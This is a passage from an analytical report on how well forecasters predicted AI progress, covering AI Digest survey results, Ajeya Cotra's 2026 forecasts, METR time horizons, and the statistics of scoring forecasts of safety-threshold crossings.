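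Epoch AI instead thinks respondents underestimated how much models would help novices, and says that GPT-5.2 seems to have met OpenAI's definition of High. GPT-5.2 is newer than the models in the trial, so its abilities don't contradict the trial's result. They also don't show that respondents were wrong about ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had treated as High months earlier.

The survey's revenue results count against the conclusion that AI improves faster than expected on tests and more slowly in practice. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They did overestimate public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and the result was about 0.6%.

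A developer can't correct all these errors by assuming that progress will be faster than forecasters say. Adding 10 points to each of the four percentage forecasts would have reduced the average error only from 10.1 to 9.8 points. It would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath.

### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest's second survey covers 2026, so some of its year-end questions can't resolve until the year is over. But some respondents' individual forecasts are already informative. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, published ten forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. She gave five tasks an 80% chance each and five harder ones a 20% chance each.

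In August, Cotra reviewed the forecasts in Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI had clearly done two of the tasks given an 80% chance: playing a video game as well as a typical ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each of those forecasts has a Brier score of 0.04. Cotra was less sure whether AI had written a paper good enough for a top mathematics or computer science journal, which had been given a 20% chance. AI had solved open problems, but it might not have been able to explain the work well enough to write the paper.

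If that forecast counts as a "yes", the mean score for the three is 0.24, six times the mean for the first two alone. Neither figure is a fair final score, because none of the tasks can resolve "no" before the deadline. Cotra also took account of the tasks AI had not yet done when she estimated that it was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

Cotra also gave a median forecast of 24 hours for METR's longest 50% time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours (Planned Obsolescence). A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR reported up to 27 hours in November, so the median was somewhat too low. METR used new, harder tasks for that measurement, as Cotra had expected it would need to.

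Another forecast for 2026 will probably be further off. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to predict the longest task that a model would complete 80% of the time (the 80% horizon) by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours respectively. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so the experts and superforecasters expected it to double about every seven months. In November, METR reported that its 50% horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew at the same pace, it would reach about 7.5 hours by the end of the year.

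### How many crossings a fair comparison needs

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's weaknesses. The shortage is worse for forecasts that bear on safeguards. The AI Digest survey had 421 respondents, but only one of its resolved questions concerned a level that required new protections. Surveying more people would measure their beliefs more precisely, but it would not add another case of AI crossing such a level.

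More frequent questions would help a little. If AI Digest had asked for the probability that OpenAI would report a High level by the end of each quarter, the weapons question would have resolved "no" in March and June and "yes" in September. Evaluators could then have checked for false alarms as well as misses, although three related answers provide less evidence than three independent cases.

For a forecaster with a hit rate of h over n independent crossings, the standard error is:

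$$\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}}$$

With five crossings and a hit rate of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5), or about 18 percentage points. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to more than 99%, so four hits out of five can't distinguish an excellent forecaster from a poor one. The uncertainty is larger if the crossings are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, five crossings provide as much information as about 1.7 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 31 points.

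Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 64 independent crossings. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has only six capability thresholds, two in each of three areas.
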